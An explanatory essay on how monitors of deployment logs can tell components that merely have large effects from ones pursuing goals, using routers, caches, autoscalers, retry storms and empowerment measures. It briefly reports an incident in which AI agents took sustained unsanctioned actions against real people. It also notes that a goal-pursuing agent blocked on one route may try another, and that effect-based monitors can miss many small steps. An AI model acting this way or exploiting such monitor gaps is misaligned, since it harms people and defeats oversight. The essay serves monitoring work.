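# Telling goal-directed control apart from infrastructural leverage in deployment logs

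## What is the difference between shaping an outcome and pursuing one?

A deployment log is the time-stamped record of what the components of a running system received, did and changed. Engineers read these logs to find out why a service slowed down or failed, and people who oversee AI agents read them to find out what the agents have been doing. Both will come across components whose actions have large consequences. A component has *infrastructural leverage* when its place in the system gives it a large effect on later states, whatever rule sets its output. It exercises *goal-directed control* when it acts to bring a variable to some value or range and keep it there against influences that would move it. A component can have leverage and exercise control at once, which is part of why the two are hard to tell apart.

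*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early text of what became cybernetics, draws a similar distinction when it argues that not all machines are purposeful. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its orderly motion has no final condition to reach. A gun serves its user's purpose, if the user has one. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself, the paper argues, because it steers by its remaining distance from the target. A shell and a torpedo may sink the same ship, and the damage alone would not show which weapon had corrected its course.

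### A serving cluster and its log

A serving cluster, a group of computers that answers users' requests, might have a scheduler that starts requests in the order they arrive. Its router picks a server for each request using a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the request's identifier into a server number. Its cache keeps recent results in fast memory and, when full, evicts the one that has gone unused for longest. Its autoscaler adds and removes servers to keep their average load near a target, here 60 per cent. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, has a similar autoscaler. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes it as a control loop that runs every 15 seconds by default.

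The last component is an operations agent, a language model with access to the cluster's tools and an instruction to keep response time under 200 milliseconds. Companies already run such agents on live systems. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) announced one that diagnoses and repairs production failures and handles thousands of alerts a day for customers of its maker, Cognition.

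The following log lines are invented. Each gives the time, the component, the information available to it, its action, and the average response time in the minute before and the minute after.

```
14:02:10  scheduler   queue=40 first=batch-311        start batch-311           180 -> 640 ms
14:09:31  router      hash(customer-88)=7             send to server 7          190 -> 520 ms
14:15:04  cache       full, oldest=shared-text        evict shared-text         170 -> 410 ms
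14:21:45  autoscaler  servers=8 load=90% target=60%   set servers=12            450 -> 210 ms
14:30:12  ops-agent   response=380 limit=200          undo latest release       380 -> 160 ms
```

All five actions come just before a large change in response time. The scheduler's action precedes the largest change, 460 milliseconds, and the cache's and autoscaler's actions each precede a change of 240 milliseconds. The operations agent's action precedes the smallest change, 220 milliseconds, although the agent is the only one of the five with an instruction about response time.

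The direction in which response time moves is not a reliable sign of whether an action was meant to lower it, even though response time fell after the last two actions and rose after the others. A hash will sometimes happen to send a run of heavy requests to an idle server, which also lowers response time. An agent trying to lower response time may restart the wrong machine and make everything slower for a minute.

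The size of an action's effect doesn't show whether anything pursued that effect, because size depends on what lies downstream of the action. Starting a huge batch job delays the requests behind it, whoever or whatever chose to start it. If an engineer replaced the router's hash with a coin toss, each assignment would still matter about as much as before. Pursuit depends on the upstream facts that the choice of action responds to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any device could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so they do not count it as an agent.

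For someone who monitors deployed AI agents, the difference decides what to do after an alarm. An engineer who finds that a bad routing rule overloaded a server can correct the rule, but if an agent was working toward some result, blocking one route may only lead it to try another. A monitor that ranks components by effect will also report the scheduler constantly, and may miss an agent that takes many small steps in one direction. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants monitoring to do more than list large effects. Its *Technical primer* (2026) includes mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy among the things that effective monitoring can detect. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities. Data transfers have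 many possible explanations, and it took an investigation to establish that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### What the entries can and cannot reveal

Each invented line has a state, an action, and a later state. For the cache, the state is a full memory whose oldest item is a piece of shared text, the action is the eviction, and the later state includes a response time of 410 milliseconds. In many real entries, the action changes nothing. Somarouthu (2026) reports in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* that 96.9 per cent of one agent's tool calls were reads, which gather information without changing the system. An agent can therefore fill pages of a log while it looks for the cause of a failure, yet have no visible effect on the failure until it or an engineer acts on what it found.

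Given many entries, an analyst can measure how closely actions and later states go together. The usual measure is *mutual information*: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For an action A and a later state S′,

I(A; S′) = Σ p(a, s′) log₂ [ p(a, s′) / ( p(a) p(s′) ) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of action and later state. Suppose the router sends half of all requests to server 1, which always answers quickly, and half to server 2, which always answers slowly. The choice of server then settles whether the answer is quick, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If server 1 is quick nine times in ten and server 2 one time in ten, it drops to about 0.53 bits. If the servers are equally quick, it is zero. Nothing about the hash differs between these cases. The router gets its full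 bit from a difference between two servers, and response time never enters its calculation. (Empowerment, a measure of how much a component could influence what it later observes, builds on the same quantity.)

Mutual information also doesn't show what causes what. It is the same in both directions, and it can be high between two variables because something else drives both. For example, suppose the autoscaler's traffic is light half the time and heavy the other half, and that response times, again invented, are as follows.

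| | 8 servers | 12 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 180 ms | 150 ms |
| Heavy traffic | 450 ms | 210 ms |

Extra servers help in both rows. But once the autoscaler has settled, it runs eight servers in light traffic and twelve in heavy traffic, so almost all the response times in the log are the 180 and 210 milliseconds from those two cases. Anyone who only *observes* the cluster will find that responses are slower when more servers are running. An engineer could instead *intervene*, which means setting a variable from outside, by tossing a coin to choose the number of servers regardless of traffic. Response times would then average 315 milliseconds on eight servers and 180 on twelve, showing the benefit of extra servers. In the account of causation that Kenton and colleagues use, an intervention replaces the rule that normally sets a variable, and here the coin toss replaces the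 autoscaler's rule.

Traffic is the *confounder* in this example. It causes both the action and the outcome, so it can make a helpful action look harmful. Real incidents are messier. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a conference talk about keeping Anthropic's Claude models online, Palcuie described a recurring failure in which the servers lose a cache of intermediate results and must reprocess many prompts from the beginning. On the graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time Palcuie asked Claude to explain such graphs, it answered that demand had risen and the cluster needed more servers, even after six or seven corrections. Palcuie thought new colleagues would easily be drawn to the same answer. The extra load may well have caused some of the errors, but the lost cache caused both the extra load and the errors, so the right fix was to repair the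 cache.

### The parts of a feedback loop

If effects are weak evidence of pursuit, the obvious alternative is to examine the rule that selects the actions. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, describes a control system as a device that keeps some measurable property of its environment at or near a set value despite other influences on it. Kennaway adds that a control system draws on a source of energy to do this actively, which excludes a nail that holds a board in place against a good deal of force.

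Cruise control in a car has all the parts of a control loop. The *controlled variable* is the car's speed. The *reference value* is the speed the driver has chosen, say 100 kilometres per hour. When the car reaches a hill and slows to 95, the *error*, reference minus measurement, is 5. The *output* is the controller's response to the error, in this case feeding the engine more fuel. The hill is a *disturbance*, which is anything other than the controller's output that affects the controlled variable. The parts form a loop because the output changes the speed, which changes the error, which determines the next output.

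At 14:21 in the invented log, the autoscaler measured load at 90 per cent against a reference of 60 and added four servers. The log line doesn't record the disturbance, which was presumably a rise in traffic. The autoscaler was controlling load, and response time fell as a by-product. It would have added the same servers if response time had already been excellent. The question of whether a component is pursuing something therefore has to be asked about a particular variable.

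A system with a feedback loop can still miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that a machine that overshoots while chasing a moving light will correct too hard in the other direction, overshoot again, and swing more and more widely until it misses the light. They compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth.

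### Four properties that come apart

Ordinary talk of "pursuing an outcome" runs together at least four properties, and each calls for different evidence.

All five log lines show a *large effect* on later states. *Opposition to disturbances* means that when something pushes the variable one way, the component's action pushes it back. Writers in the cybernetic tradition treat this as central to purpose. *Adaptation when actions change their effects* is stricter, and Kenton and colleagues base their definition of an agent on it. Their example is a heater that someone has altered so that it cools. An ordinary thermostat will not adapt to the change, so when the room is too cold it will switch the "heater" on and make the room colder. The last property is *behaviour well predicted by an objective*. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition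 of this kind by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a choice is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it optimises some stated quantity predicts it well. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze scores high, while one that wanders at random gets the lowest score.

The thermostat shows opposition without adaptation. The rock in the pipe fits an objective perfectly but neither opposes nor adapts to anything. Similarly, on a day when users keep returning to the same few items, the cache's eviction of the least recently used item may be exactly what a component pursuing fast responses would do, but the fit will disappear when the pattern of requests changes. A component can also adapt with hardly any effect. Suppose someone has withdrawn the operations agent's permission to undo releases. The agent tries a restart, then a change of settings, then a message to the engineer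 on call, but response time stays at 380 milliseconds. A ranking by effect would put this agent below the cache, even though the agent is the clearest case of pursuit among these examples.

Each of the four is a matter of degree. An autoscaler may offset most of a surge in traffic or only a little of it. An agent may change its method after one failure or after forty. Opposition may also exist but not appear in a short record. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for the snake's eyes to guide the movement once it has begun, so a record of the strike alone would contain no correction.

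Fit to an objective is the hardest of the four to grade, because a poor fit can have more than one cause. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through grids toward a goal square. Its share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, although the goal stayed the same, so a low score may reflect a hard task or a weak agent. In another version, the researchers left a key on the grid but removed the door it opened, and the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It is difficult to tell from the moves alone whether this was a lapse in pursuing the goal square or a slight tendency to seek keys.

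Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that such scores can never be objective, because they measure how well a formal model fits a system, and someone has to choose the model. For the operations agent, "keep response time under 200 milliseconds" and "stop the alarm from sounding" predict the same actions while the alarm is set at 200. An engineer could begin to tell them apart by moving the alarm to 300. The result would give a monitor a reason to prefer one description of the agent, though it would not answer the philosophical objection.

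## Do schedulers, routers and caches ever exercise control?

In the invented cluster, the scheduler, router and cache followed fixed rules, while the autoscaler steered toward a target. In real systems, a component's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, since some routers correct imbalances between servers and some caches revise their own settings. To classify a component, an analyst needs to know what its rule takes as input and whether the component's earlier actions have altered that input, because a rule can't correct an error that its input doesn't reflect.

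### Fixed rules

A first-in-first-out scheduler starts whichever request has waited longest. Round-robin scheduling sends requests to servers in a fixed rotation, such as 1, 2, 3, then 1 again. Neither rule takes account of whether the servers are keeping up. Suppose two servers can each finish 10 requests a second and 12 requests arrive each second, so round-robin sends 6 to each. If server 2 slows to 4 a second, its queue grows by 2 every second. After a minute, 120 requests are waiting there, server 1 is idle much of the time, and round-robin is still sending 6 requests a second to each server.

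Consistent hashing is harder to recognise as a fixed rule. In the simplest form of hash routing, the router divides the hash by the number of servers and uses the remainder to pick one. Going from four servers to five then changes the destination of about four requests in five, which causes many cache misses if each server has cached the data of its usual customers. Consistent hashing gives every server and every request a position on a ring, and each request goes to the first server clockwise. Adding a fifth server then moves only about one request in five. When a server drops out, its requests pass to the next one along, which can look in a log as though the router had found a way around the failure. But the router only applied the same rule to a shorter list of servers, which usually comes from a separate health checker. It would have sent the requests to that next server even if the server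 was already overloaded.

The invented cache evicts the least recently used item. *One Up on LRU* (Megiddo and Modha, 2003) describes this as the most common policy. The cache keeps its items in a list, moves each item to the head when it is requested, and drops the item at the tail when it needs room. This rule never uses the *hit rate*, the share of requests that the cache can answer, although the contents follow the traffic closely and can look well chosen. If a backup job reads a million files once each, those files push out the popular ones and the hit rate falls sharply, but the cache keeps evicting from the tail.

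Fixed rules can also do great damage. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, traces a major outage that October partly to a clean-up rule. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of a program keep its network addresses up to date by applying a series of plans. One copy was running unusually late and overwrote a new plan with a much older one. Another copy had just finished applying the newest plan, and its clean-up step deleted any plan that was many generations older, including the old plan that was now live. This immediately removed all the addresses for the service's regional entry point. The clean-up step had enormous leverage, but it only followed a rule about the age of plans.

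### Rules that respond to their own results

A router can read more than a request's identifier. One that sends long prompts to the fastest server is responding to prompt length, a likely cause of delay, without checking whether the delay falls. Engineers call this *feedforward*, as opposed to *feedback*, in which the component acts on the measured result.

A join-the-shortest-queue router counts the requests waiting at each server and picks the one with the fewest. When server 2 slows down in the example above, its queue starts to grow, so the router sends more requests to server 1. Both queues stay short because the servers can still finish 14 requests a second together, and only 12 arrive. Each choice changes the queues that the router reads before its next choice, which forms a feedback loop.

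This router has no explicit numerical target, but it counteracts anything that makes one queue longer than the other. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests imbalance as the natural measure of how far a load balancer is from its good states. The router controls the difference between the queues but not their combined length or the total waiting time. If both servers slow to 4 requests a second, the backlog grows by 4 requests every second, and the router only divides it evenly between them.

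TCP, the protocol that much of the internet uses to deliver data reliably, has a feedback loop in every sender. Allman, Paxson and Blanton (2009) describe the standard version in *TCP Congestion Control*. The sender keeps a *congestion window*, a limit on how much unacknowledged data it may have in transit. After a start-up phase, it widens the window by about one segment, or packet of data, per round trip. When three duplicate acknowledgements suggest that a segment was lost, the sender resends it and cuts the window to about half the data in transit. With 20 segments in transit, one loss cuts the window to 10, and the sender needs about ten round trips to get back to 20. This is called *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*. If no acknowledgements arrive before a timer runs out, the sender cuts the window to one segment, widens it quickly to half its former level, and then widens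 it slowly again.

No configuration file holds a reference value for this loop. Allman and colleagues recommend setting the initial threshold for slowing down as high as possible, so that the network determines the sending rate rather than an arbitrary limit in the sender's computer. The window therefore grows until the path overflows, then shrinks and grows again. Its peaks get lower when other senders join the path and higher when they leave. This still counts as goal-directed control, because the sender brings the amount of data in transit into a range that the path can carry and returns it there when other traffic shifts the range.

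The sender, however, measures loss. Networks sometimes deliver segments in the wrong order, which produces duplicate acknowledgements, as loss does. After three duplicate acknowledgements, the sender slows down even if the path has plenty of spare capacity. An analyst who assumed that the sender could measure congestion directly would find this response baffling.

### The autoscaler's arithmetic

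The autoscaler in Kubernetes has an explicit reference value. At each check it compares a measurement with its target and computes

desired replicas = ⌈ current replicas × current value / target value ⌉,

where a replica is one running copy of a program and the brackets mean "round up". Four replicas at 90 per cent load, with a target of 60, give 4 × 90/60 = 6. (The step from eight servers to twelve in the invented log follows from the same formula.) If the amount of work stays the same and spreads evenly, each of the six replicas will then run at 60 per cent. The formula takes for granted that extra replicas relieve the existing ones.

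Even with a formula this simple, the target can be hard to recover from a log. By default the autoscaler does nothing while the measurement is within 10 per cent of the target, so a target of 60 allows any load from 54 to 66. Rounding up can also hold the load well below the target. If four replicas are running at 80 per cent, the formula gives 5.33, which is rounded up to six, and the load falls to about 53 per cent. This is just outside the tolerated range, but the formula gives six again, so the load stays there. An analyst who took the average load to be the reference value would underestimate the target by about seven percentage points.

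The autoscaler can add replicas at its next check, but it removes them only down to the highest replica count it computed in the past five minutes. A three-minute dip in load therefore triggers no action, and in a log containing only such dips, nothing would seem to be controlling the load.

If engineers give the autoscaler several measurements, it computes a number of replicas for each and uses the largest. When it has one target for load and another for queue length, the measurement that determines the number of replicas may change from one check to the next. A test of whether the autoscaler controls load might then fail during an hour when queue length was setting the number.

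### Rules that revise themselves

Megiddo and Modha's Adaptive Replacement Cache does respond to its own mistakes. It keeps one list of items that users have recently requested only once and another of items they have requested at least twice. One number sets a target length for the once-only list. When the cache needs room, it removes the oldest item on the once-only list if that list has reached its target, and the oldest item on the other list if it hasn't.

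The cache also stores the names, but not the contents, of items it recently evicted from each list. A request for one of these items suggests that it should have stayed. The cache raises the target if the item came from the once-only list and lowers it if the item came from the other list. The target usually moves by one, but it moves further if the item's name is in the smaller of the two sets of stored names. For example, if the cache stores 100 names from the once-only list and 300 from the other, a request for one of the 100 items raises the target by 3.

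In simulations on recorded and synthetic workloads, this cache always had a higher hit rate than least-recently-used eviction, but the margin varied widely. Its hit rate was 20.00 per cent, compared with 9.19 per cent, on a storage benchmark with long one-time scans, but only 39.91 per cent, compared with 38.05 per cent, on the combined records of 14 workstations.

Megiddo and Modha (2003) write that the ARC cache policy "never becomes complacent and never stops adapting". It adapts by changing a single number between zero and the size of the cache. They also show that if an engineer fixes this number in advance, the result is an ordinary fixed policy.

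While the target length of the once-only list is free to change, the cache contains two loops. One steers the list's length toward the target, and the other adjusts the target after evictions that turned out badly. Neither compares the hit rate with a desired value. If traffic shifts to items the cache has never held, the hit rate may collapse while the target stays the same, because the cache has no record of evicting any of the missed items. So the cache controls the length of a list and tunes itself toward more hits, but it doesn't hold the hit rate at a set level.

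Machine learning can also produce schedulers and routers, but a component trained toward an objective does not necessarily pursue it after deployment. Suppose a company trains a small neural network to choose between a cheap language model and an expensive one for each question, rewarding good answers and subtracting the cost of the model used. The router's choices may fit that objective very well. But if the company then freezes the network, and the network reads only the question, it is a fixed rule, like a hash. If an update makes the cheap model worse at tax questions, the router will keep sending it the same tax questions as before.

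A learned router that also reads queue lengths may have learned to avoid busy models, which would form a feedback loop much like join-the-shortest-queue. If it keeps updating itself from users' ratings, it is closer to the Adaptive Replacement Cache, but with many adjustable parameters instead of one. If engineers instead retrain it every week, the tax questions eventually go to a different model, but the correction depends on the engineers and takes days, so a log from one afternoon would show only a fixed rule.

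### Overload that outlasts its cause

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and treat behavior that merely persists as goal-directed. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes failures that begin with a temporary trigger, such as a surge in traffic, and continue after the trigger has gone because the system's own response keeps it overloaded. Retries are a common cause. Clients that get no response resend their requests, and the extra load delays responses to other clients, which then retry too.

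Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, went through hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, at organizations including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Retries sustained more than half of them. The reports often lacked detail, so some of the 21 are judgement calls. Companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents, so the survey shows that these failures recur in serious outages but not how often they occur overall.

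The same researchers also deliberately caused a metastable failure. They ran a database on three servers at about 6,200 successful requests a second, with clients that waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. Then they cut the main server's processing power by 80 per cent for ten seconds. After they restored it, attempted requests peaked at around 20,000 a second while successful ones fell to about 600. The database had not recovered when the run ended at 500 seconds. It did recover when they cut processing power by 78 per cent instead of 80, or for nine seconds instead of ten.

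A monitor that tracked only the load would show it jumping to a new level and staying there after the push had ended, as though something were holding it there. Such a state can persist even when operators try to correct it. Huang and colleagues report that operators at Twitter cut the load on a service to more than 20 per cent below its level before the trouble began, but the success rate kept falling. It stopped falling only once they had cut enough load, and it stayed below the service's target until they restarted the service. Waiting requests were filling the memory, so the software spent more time clearing it, which slowed the requests further.

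Nothing in these systems was aiming at overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to components that would each stabilize alone but keep disrupting one another. In their model of a retry storm, clients send 30 new requests per time step to a server that can handle 35, and the server processes requests in order of arrival. A retrier resends every unanswered request every four steps. The server has room for five retries per step, which is the number that 20 unanswered requests generate. With more than 20 unanswered, requests arrive faster than the server can handle them. Because it processes them in order, it spends more and more of its time on retries of requests it has already answered.

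In this model, the server works to reduce its queue, and the retrier works to reduce its list of unanswered requests. Both exercise control in a small way, but together they keep the system in a state where neither succeeds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest either having the server put new requests ahead of retries or having the retrier wait longer after each failed attempt. Either fix changes only the order or timing of the work and leaves the components' goals the same. First-in-first-out scheduling, one of the most passive rules in computing, was helping to sustain the failure. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) use queueing models and simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable, so engineers can foresee this kind of persistent failure without assuming that any component has it as a goal.

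The outage at AWS led to a failure of this kind. EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, has a manager program that keeps a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases ran out while DynamoDB was unreachable. By 2:25 in the morning engineers had restored the database's addresses, and the manager began to re-establish the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. The last leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed. If the manager was pursuing any goal, it was recovery, which its own retries were preventing. An analyst would have to look for that goal in the manager's queued work, because the state in which the system was stuck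 suggested the opposite.

### How much a component's name reveals

Components with the same name can use different mechanisms. A cache may be a list that drops its last item or a program that retunes itself after bad evictions, and a router may be a hash or a loop that evens out queues. Settings can also change a component's mechanism. In Kubernetes, engineers can switch off scaling in one direction, and an autoscaler that can't remove replicas will counteract a rise in load but not a fall. Once it reaches the maximum number of replicas its engineers allow, it can't counteract a further rise either.

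Calling a component an "agent" doesn't show that it exercises goal-directed control either. A language model instructed only to restart the server whenever an alarm sounds is following a fixed rule for as long as it obeys. Its log will look like that of a ten-line script, even if the model is capable of far more.

Names are a reasonable guide to which components to examine first, because most components called autoscalers contain a feedback loop and a plain hash router contains none. The configuration in force at the time is much better evidence of whether a component exercised control, since it can show which measurements the component received and which of its settings could change.

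## What does empowerment measure, and what does it miss?

Some components, such as language models, have no rule that an engineer could read in a configuration file. A language model's choices depend on billions of weights, and its written instructions may leave most of those choices open. An analyst might therefore want to score such a component by its influence on what follows. *Empowerment*, a well-studied score of this kind, measures how many different futures a component could bring about. This makes it a good measure of leverage but a poor sign of goal-directed control.

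### Actions as messages

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to measure how well placed an organism is, in a way that would work for any species and any task. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and in each case the benefit is a wider choice of what to do next. To put these choices on one scale, Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor readings as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, or the most information that the actions could carry into the readings:

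E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading n steps later, and the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing the actions.

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a component could choose, so it doesn't depend on how the component actually chooses. The router's choices in the earlier example carry 0.53 bits when it splits requests evenly between a server that is quick nine times in ten and one that is quick one time in ten. If it sends nine requests in ten to the quicker server, its choices carry only 0.21 bits. Its empowerment is still 0.53 bits, because it could go back to an even split.

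The measure also ignores any effect that the agent can't sense. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but Klyubin and colleagues don't count this as control unless the patient somehow perceives the result. Anyone applying the measure to a computing system has to decide what each component observes, and that choice affects the score. A router that receives data on which server handled each request has more empowerment than one that receives data only on whether the response was quick.

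### Three bits for a router, one for a heater

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction, *Empowerment*, that when every action has exactly one outcome, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. A router that chooses among eight distinguishable backend servers has log₂ 8 = 3 bits per choice. If two of the servers gave identical replies, it would have log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits.

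A thermostat that switches a heater on or off has an empowerment of at most 1 bit per choice, and less if draughts sometimes hide the heater's effect on the temperature. A ranking by empowerment puts the router well above the thermostat, even though the thermostat will hold a room near 20 degrees through a cold night and the router may not hold anything steady.

The switch would have the same empowerment score if a child flicked it at random. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. In a thermostat, the controller is what distinguishes control from random switching.

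### Finding the maximum

When outcomes are uncertain, analysts usually compute the capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. It begins by giving every action the same probability. For each action a, it then calculates how much the outcomes of that action differ from the average:

d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [ p(s′ | a) / p(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s′, and p(s′) is the probability of an outcome averaged over all actions at their current probabilities. The algorithm multiplies each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more likely. The average of d(a) is the current estimate of empowerment, and the algorithm stops when this hardly changes.

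Suppose server 1 always answers quickly and server 2 does so half the time. With the probability split evenly between them, d is 0.415 bits for server 1 and 0.208 for server 2, which gives an estimate of 0.311. The first update moves the split to about 54-46 and the estimate to 0.317. Further updates approach a 60-40 split and an estimate of 0.322 bits. At that split, d is the same for both servers, so the probabilities stop changing.

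The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the action sequence. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which uses the same algorithm, points out that each extra step multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of actions. A router that chooses among eight backends has more than a billion possible sequences over ten requests.

Estimating empowerment from a log poses a harder problem, because the algorithm needs the probability of each outcome when someone *sets* the action. Salge and colleagues allow an analyst to use ordinary recorded data only after ruling out common causes of the action and the outcome, and any effect of the outcome on the action. A hash router comes close to meeting this condition, because a hash of the request's identifier doesn't depend on how busy the servers are. A thermostat doesn't meet it, because cold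 weather leads it to switch the heater on and also affects the later temperature. The log will also contain no case of the heater running in a warm room, since the thermostat never does that. Empowerment is therefore easier to estimate for the hash router than for the thermostat.

### High scores at doorways

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why routers score so high on this measure. The paper proves that the states with the highest empowerment are central ones, meaning that widely different futures are within reach. In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow door. When the calculation looks far enough ahead, empowerment peaks at the door, where a step to either side commits the agent to a different region. A router occupies a similar position in a cluster, because every request passes through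 it on its way to one of the servers. This is only an analogy, as Ji and colleagues didn't study computing infrastructure.

They also found that high empowerment guarantees an agent a certain minimum benefit, on average, in achieving its goals, if the world has a finite number of states and the goals are drawn at random without favouring any state. The more empowered of two positions is still not necessarily the better one. Where states vary continuously, the guarantee fails altogether, because a position can offer any number of distinguishable futures that are almost equally good. For example, a cluster might have eight backends that always answer in 100, 101 and so on up to 107 milliseconds. If response times are measured precisely enough, the router has its full 3 bits of empowerment, but its choice can change the response time by at most 7 milliseconds.

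### The information in actual choices

A more natural measure for a log is *effective empowerment*, the information that the actions actually taken carry about later states, given the current state. Ji and colleagues compare the two measures to a hiker who stands on a peak with many trails available and a hiker who walks down different trails on different days. For single actions, the formula is

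I(A; S′ | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′),

where S is the current state, A the action and S′ a later state. H(A | S) is the uncertainty about the action, in bits, for someone who knows the current state. H(A | S, S′) is what remains of that uncertainty once they also know the later state. This remainder can't be negative, so

I(A; S′ | S) ≤ H(A | S).

An action can't carry more information than there was uncertainty about it, so effective empowerment is at most H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action once the state is known. For a good controller, this limit can be very low. If a thermostat always switches the heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, anyone who knows the temperature knows the action, so its effective empowerment is zero however steady it keeps the room. A router that picks one of eight backends at random has 3 bits of uncertainty in its choice, and it scores all 3 if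 the later state shows which backend it picked.

Language models usually choose with some randomness, so their effective empowerment is seldom exactly zero, but it can fall as an agent becomes more reliable. Suppose an operations agent picks the same repair for a particular fault 99 times in 100. Its effective empowerment in that state is at most about 0.08 bits. If it chose at random between a useful repair and a harmful one, it could score 1 bit.

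### What the log leaves out

The thermostat scores zero only if the log records the temperature it measured. If that column is missing, the heater seems to go on and off for no visible reason, and the score can rise to as much as 1 bit. A hash router shows the same effect more strongly. Its choices are fully predictable and its score is zero when the log includes the request identifiers, but without them it looks exactly like the random router.

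| Component | Empowerment | Effective empowerment, input logged | Effective empowerment, input missing | Holds a variable steady? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random router, 8 backends | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits | No |
| Hash router, 8 backends | 3 bits | 0 | 3 bits | No |
| Thermostat, on-off heater | at most 1 bit | 0 | at most 1 bit | Yes |

These values follow from the definitions, not from tests on real logs. They assume that the later state reveals which backend handled a request and that the hash spreads requests evenly.

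A missing input can also create a score where there is no influence at all. Take the earlier autoscaler, which runs more servers during the half of the time when traffic is heavy, and suppose that the extra servers don't help, perhaps because the real bottleneck is a database. Responses take 180 milliseconds in light traffic and 450 in heavy traffic. If the log omits traffic, the number of servers predicts the response time perfectly, and the autoscaler scores 1 bit for an effect it doesn't have. (Transfer entropy and causal strength, two other measures of influence, raise the same question of what else was driving both variables.)

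By contrast, Salge and colleagues show that empowerment in the original sense can only fall or stay the same as the agent knows less about its situation. Suppose a button toggles a light. Someone who can see the light has 1 bit of empowerment over it, but someone who can't see it, and for whom on and off are equally likely beforehand, has none, because the light ends up on half the time whether or not they press the button.

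With language-model agents, incomplete logs are a serious problem. An agent may act on a long conversation, a memory file and several documents, while the log records only the latest message. Its actions will then seem less predictable than they were, and an analyst could mistake that apparent unpredictability for influence.

One possible remedy is to measure influence in the other direction as well. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the information that its observations carry into its actions. The random router has none, since it ignores everything it observes, while a thermostat in changeable weather has some. Plasticity therefore puts the thermostat above the random router, correcting the order that effective empowerment gives. Unfortunately, the hash router has up to 3 bits of plasticity, because the identifiers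 it receives determine all its choices. Plasticity also has a version of the thermostat's problem. Abel and colleagues show that every agent has zero plasticity in an environment that responds to actions in a fully predictable way, because the agent's observations never contain new information.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment. A hash router would qualify, at least if empowerment measures what a system could do. That may be acceptable for a very broad definition of agency, but it wouldn't help anyone find the component that is pursuing a goal.

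### An estimator for language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces EELMA, an estimator of effective empowerment intended to measure how capable an agent is without designing a test for each task. The obvious method, counting how often each action leads from one state to another, fails on text because two sentences that describe the same state in different words count as two states.

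EELMA first turns each observation and action into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains small neural networks on a matching task. Given an observation from an agent's run, they must pick out an observation that really came later in that run from a batch that also contains observations from other runs. They do this once with the agent's action as an additional clue and once without it. If the action makes the right match easier to find, it carried information about what came next. The estimate is the average difference between the two matching scores:

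Ê = average of [ score(o, a, o*) − score(o, o*) ],

where o is the current observation, a is the action, and o* is the later observation. Machine-learning researchers call this a *contrastive* method, because the networks learn by contrasting the true match with false ones. Song and colleagues adapted it from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which applied it to AI assistants in simple games, such as one in which the assistant clears blocks out of a person's way.

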